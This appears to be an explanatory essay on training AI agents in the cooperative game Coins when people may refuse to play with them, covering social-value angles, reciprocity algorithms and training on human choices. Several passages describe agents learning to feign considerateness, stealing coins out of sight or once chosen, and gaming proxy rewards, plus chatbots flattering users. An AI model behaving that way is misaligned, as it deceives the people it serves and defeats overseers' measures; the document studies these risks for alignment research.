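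The study was small, and its participants did not know that one partner was a machine, so they had little reason to look for signs of one. Both partners were there to win trust, so the study did not compare a sincere partner with an insincere one. Still, participants trusted the model more than the human partner even after a week of conversation.

Time probably helps people most when they can see that they were treated badly. A participant in Coins can see an agent take their coin, so they learn more about its policy from another round. Someone who follows bad medical advice or never apologises to a friend may not find out that the chatbot misled them. Knowing that the advice comes from a machine doesn't seem to help either. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed their judgement just as much.

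If an agent never knows which round is the last, it may have to keep pretending to be prosocial indefinitely. In Coins, it would then spare the participant's coins in every round, leaving the participant as well off as they would be with a sincerely prosocial agent. In conversation, however, a model could flatter someone forever without helping them.

### Testing for performed warmth in a game

All the evidence that training can make an AI more appealing and less helpful comes from language models. The prediction that a Coins agent would learn to feign warmth is an extrapolation from them, and the effect may be weaker in Coins because players can see which coins the agent picks up. An experiment could test this by training agents on people's decisions to keep them and periodically having new participants play with the updated agents. If more people kept the agents as training went on but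 participants' scores stopped rising, the agents would probably be improving only in appearance.

A second version could make the game more like a conversation by hiding half of the room from the participant. An agent that had learned to treat its partner well would leave the participant's coins alone in both halves, while one that had learned only to look considerate would take only the ones in the hidden half.

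## What should an agent be trained to maximise if people can refuse to play with it?

An agent trained only to be chosen may learn to seem considerate without being so. The table compares seven objectives a developer could use in Coins. The first two rows are based on experiments in which people played Coins, and the other five are predictions from the payoffs and from research on other games.

| Objective | Likely behaviour in Coins | Would people choose it? | Can people exploit it? | What training or play requires |
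|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points (0°) | Takes every coin it can reach | Least popular when steady | Hardly | Its own points |
| Both players' points (45°) | Takes only its own colour | Preferred to selfish agents | Yes | Both players' points |
| The partner's points (90°) | Never competes for a coin | Probably, under the shifted rules | Completely | The partner's points |
| A high joint score with a small gap | Takes the partner's coins when it is behind | Uncertain | Only partly | Both running totals |
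| Reciprocity | Takes only its own colour until the partner steals | Probably, among people who don't steal | Briefly | The partner's moves, or its own points |
| Predicted ratings | Whatever raises the predicted rating | Probably | Yes, if people like forgiving agents | Ratings from many people |
| Being chosen again | Spares the partner's coins, at least until the choice | Yes, if training works | Yes | People's choices |

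How much it matters that people exploit an agent depends on who receives the agent's points. Stealing from an agent in the Coins studies apparently harmed no person, but if an agent trades or bargains for an owner, the owner bears its losses.

### The partner's points alone

At 90°, the SVO formula includes only the partner's points. The next table shows what a 90° agent gains from each thing that can happen to a coin.

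| Coin | Who takes it | Original rules | Shifted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's colour | Agent | 0 | +2 |
| Agent's colour | Partner | +1 | +3 |
| Partner's colour | Agent | −2 | 0 |
| Partner's colour | Partner | +1 | +3 |
| Either colour | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

Under the original rules, the agent has no reason to collect its own coins. It does best to keep out of the way, since the partner earns a point even by taking a coin of the agent's colour. A participant would score about the same as they would alone, so they would have no financial reason to keep the agent.

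Under the shifted rules, the partner gains 2 points whenever the agent collects a coin of the agent's own colour. The agent therefore has a reason to collect these coins, except those the partner is about to take. Even a very fast participant would lose nothing by keeping this agent, but would lose points by keeping a 45° agent that competes for coins of its own colour.

Training 90° agents with copies of themselves would probably fail under the original rules. Neither copy gains from its own pickups, so both could end up standing still with a joint score of zero, no better than two selfish agents. McKee and colleagues (2020) quote a similar observation from social psychology that when one person acts only for a partner's benefit, the partner often does better by pursuing their own interest than by being equally selfless.

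The payoffs also determine how widely a developer can apply results from the two angles in the Coins studies, 0° and 45°. Under the original rules, an agent gains by leaving even stray coins of the other colour once its angle is above 26.6°. Its angle must exceed 71.6°, where sin θ − 2 cos θ becomes greater than cos θ, before it gives up its own coins to a partner who wants them. A perfect learner would therefore play the same way at every angle between these two thresholds, so 45° can stand for all of them. Likewise, 0° can stand for any positive angle below 18.4°.

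So the untested angles in Coins are mainly the very generous ones. But the thresholds would differ in another game, and real learners may not reach the best policy at every angle. The two tested angles also can't show how people would respond to an agent whose generosity depends on how they treat it.

### Equal scores

Mayer and colleagues found that people preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and suggest that people want a partner that lets them contribute meaningfully. An agent rewarded only for equality could stand still, however, because a score of 0 each is as equal as 10 each. A developer could instead use

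U = joint score − λ × gap between the scores,

where λ is the weight on equality.

Suppose that, under the original rules, a participant steals one of the agent's coins and goes 3 points ahead. The participant is about to collect a coin of their own colour. If the agent lets them, the joint score rises by 1 and the gap grows to 4. If the agent takes the coin, the joint score falls by 1 and the gap falls to 0. The agent therefore retaliates if λ is above 1/2. If λ is above 1, it also stops collecting its own coins whenever it is ahead, because each one adds 1 point to both the joint score and the gap.

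A λ between 1/2 and 1 avoids this idleness, but the agent would also take coins from a participant who was 3 points ahead through luck or speed. That participant would probably think it selfish. Reciprocity is a better defence because it depends on what the partner did.

### Why copies don't teach an agent to defend itself

Early in training, two 45° copies take coins of both colours more or less at random. Retaliating then lowers an agent's reward without reducing later thefts, because the other copy's thefts don't depend on what the agent does. Later, both copies leave each other's coins alone, so there is nothing to retaliate against. Neither copy ever meets a partner that steals when it goes unpunished and stops when it is punished. Retaliation increases an agent's reward only against a partner like that, so the agents never learn to retaliate, although their networks have enough memory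 to do so.

Selfish agents trained with each other don't discover reciprocity reliably either. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of simple agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that lasted 20 rounds on average. The agents could remember the previous round, which is enough for tit-for-tat, and each game started as if both had just cooperated. Even so, they learned to cooperate reliably only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that defecting was no longer advantageous.

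### Conditional cooperators

Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy was to build the reciprocity in. Their algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), works as follows.

1. The developer trains two policies through self-play, a selfish one on each player's own points and a cooperative one on the joint score.
2. The agent starts the game with the cooperative policy.
3. When the partner makes a move that the cooperative policy would not have made, the agent simulates the game many times from that move and many times from the recommended one. The difference in the partner's average points is an estimate of what the partner gained.
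4. The agent keeps a running total of these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than they gained.
5. It then resets the total and goes back to cooperating.

In the example round with ten coins of each colour, a participant gains 1 point by stealing a coin that the agent was about to take. Mutual cooperation earns each player 10 points more than mutual defection over 300 steps, or one point more every 30 steps. The agent would therefore have to play selfishly for a little over 30 steps, about six seconds, to make the theft unprofitable on average.

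Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the algorithm in a tournament of Coins between artificial agents. The table gives the average score of the strategy in each row.

| Strategy | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Always defects | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |

Defecting against a pure cooperator raises a player's score from 68 to 109, but defecting against amTFT lowers it from 65 to 32. A new selfish agent trained against each of these strategies learned to cooperate only with amTFT.

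They also tried an agent that defected permanently as soon as its partner made any unexpected move. It scored only 2 against a copy of itself, because two cooperative players may take different routes to the same coin. amTFT ignores such differences unless the partner gains from them. This should make it suitable for people, who often hesitate or wander and usually just lose points by doing so.

However, amTFT has to see every move and simulate the game as it plays. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proposed an agent that tracks only its own points. Games simulated beforehand give the number of points it should have at each moment with a cooperative partner and with a selfish one, and the developer sets a threshold between the two. The agent uses the same two policies as amTFT, cooperating while its total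 is above the threshold and playing selfishly while it is below. Once the agent has turned selfish, its partner can restore cooperation sooner by giving it extra points, which the researchers call "giving flowers to apologize". In Coins, this agent did about as well as amTFT.

It is vulnerable to bad luck. In a version of the video game Pong where each goal had a 10% chance of making the other player lose 20 points, defectors could exploit it in games of 1,000 steps but could not exploit amTFT.

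A one-minute round of Coins may cause similar trouble. Suppose the players collect all of the roughly 18 coins. Under the original rules, a cooperative agent would average 9 points with a considerate participant and −4.5 with one who takes every coin they can, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.7, so it could tell the two apart fairly easily. Under the shifted rules, the averages would be 45 and 31.5, with standard deviations of 10.8 and 8.7, so the agent would often mistake a shortage of coins for a participant taking its coins. It could instead track the gap between the two scores, as Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest for some games where luck affects both players equally. Under either set of rules, a considerate participant would on average finish level with the agent and an inconsiderate one 18 points ahead, with standard deviations of about 4 and 7.

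No study seems to have let people choose whether to keep a conditional cooperator as a co-player in Coins. Participants who don't take its coins could hardly tell it from an ordinary prosocial agent, and should like it as much. Those who do would probably like it less. An agent trained to be chosen by both groups might therefore learn not to defend itself.

### Training with more varied partners

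Another remedy is to let agents practise with partners that behave differently from themselves. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained selfish agents on a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. The partner was another learning agent in half of the games and followed a random fixed rule for when to cooperate in the rest. The agents had to work out during the game which kind of partner they had. Trained this way, they learned to cooperate with each other. When they trained only with another learner, or knew who their partner was, they defected.

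A partner can extort an agent that adapts to it, pushing the agent into cooperating on unequal terms. Weis and colleagues showed this by freezing an adaptive agent and training a new one against it. But when two extortionate agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation. A person might also discover how to extort one of these agents, but the researchers did not test this.

An agent that will play with people would benefit most from practice partners that behave like people. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a model that generates a new simulated partner for each game, covering a range of human styles. The agent learns by reinforcement to do well with all of them, rather than simply copying human play. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds an adversary that searches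 for partners the agent handles badly. With real people in Overcooked, the resulting agent did about as well as the previous best method in one kitchen and 38% better in a more complex one.

The Overcooked players shared a score, so the simulated partners had no reason to steal. Simulated partners for Coins would have to include some who steal, and existing language models may be poor substitutes for people. According to *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 28.5% of rounds when partners were shuffled, while several open-source models cooperated in more than 80%. An agent that practised with these models would meet far too few exploiters.

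### Choice as a test or as a reward

The simplest way to use partner choice is to train an agent on a different objective and then see whether people keep it as a partner. Training the agent on those choices would make them weaker evidence, and the developer would need another test to tell whether it had learned to treat people well or only to appeal to them.

It would also be hard to collect enough human choices to train an agent directly. The Coins agents trained for 50 million steps, or about 100,000 rounds, while Study 3 produced 301 choices. A developer would instead have to train the agent on a model that predicts people's choices, and the agent could exploit the model's mistakes. For example, a model based on Studies 1 and 2 would reward agents for seeming slightly incompetent. An agent might then learn to miss its own coins, which under the shifted rules leaves the participant 2 points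 worse off each time.

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained an AI planner to share out a common resource so that a group's total return was as high as possible. After studying its policy, they wrote a simpler one that people could understand, which performed about as well and was more popular. Popularity was not part of the training objective, but it helped them choose between two policies that already performed well.

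The best argument for training on choices comes from *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). Four players with unequal endowments paid into a fund, which grew by 60%, and an AI system decided how to divide it. The researchers trained the system to win the votes of simulated players that imitated real ones. Then 2,508 people played under two policies and voted on which to use in a further round for money. The AI's policy beat three standard ones, with 66%, 61% and 54.5% of the vote. It rewarded players for the share of their endowment they contributed, and gave almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half.

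It mattered that the first AI was trained with simulated players that imitated real people. A second AI, trained with simulated players that only maximised their earnings, favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the richest stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. When participants chose between the two policies, 57% voted for the first AI's.

Training for votes probably worked here because the system could influence players only through what it paid them, and they experienced the results over ten rounds. A Coins agent can influence people in more ways, so a developer who trained it on their choices would need safeguards. One is to keep the joint score in the reward. In the example round under the shifted rules, an agent that starts stealing once it has been chosen gains 5 points but lowers the joint score by 10, so rewarding it for the joint score as well as for being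 kept would leave it no reason to steal. Another safeguard is to show people their scores before they choose. The developer could also test the finished agent on new people, using a measure not used in training.

### What neither scores nor preferences capture

McKee and colleagues warn that measuring preferences doesn't solve the problem of aligning AI with human values. They cite *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021), which argues that a measurable objective can differ from what its designers want. One agent, trained to score points in a boat-racing game, went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Satisfying people's preferences can also lead to bad results, because those preferences may be misinformed, irrational or unethical. In Coins, for example, a fast participant might keep an agent without realising that they would earn more alone,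 and another might keep one to rob it.

Gabriel and Ghazavi want AI systems to follow principles that the people affected by them would widely endorse. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, likewise argues for seeking fair principles that people can accept despite their moral disagreements, rather than the one true morality. In Coins, "take only your own colour" is an obvious candidate, since both players do better if both follow it. Such a principle is harder to find when players start with unequal endowments. Gabriel and Ghazavi also acknowledge concerns that the groups who write principles for AI do not represent everyone affected.

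They also object that alignment research usually considers one person and one machine. Partner choice has the same limitation. A cyclist can't refuse to share the road with a self-driving car that a commuter has chosen to ride in. The cyclist also lacks the protections that even the richest player had in Koster's investment game, which were a vote and the option to stop contributing.

Suppose a game of Coins had a third player, Green, but only Red decided whether to keep the agent. Under the original rules, the agent would gain 1 point by taking a green coin, Green would lose 2, and Red would lose nothing. An agent trained on its own points and Red's would take Green's coins whenever it could. An agent trained to be chosen by Red might do the same, unless Red noticed and objected.

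Giving the agent a prosocial angle towards everyone helps less than one might expect, because the formula that McKee and colleagues used averages the other players' rewards. In a game with n players, the loss to one owner counts for only 1/(n − 1) as much as it would with a single partner. The agent leaves a coin that its owner is about to take only if

tan θ > (n − 1)/3.

The minimum angle is 18.4° with two players, 45° with four and 53.1° with five. A 45° agent that leaves its partner's coins alone in the two-player game would have a reason to steal in a five-player game. Adding up the other players' rewards instead of averaging them would keep the minimum at 18.4° for any number of players.
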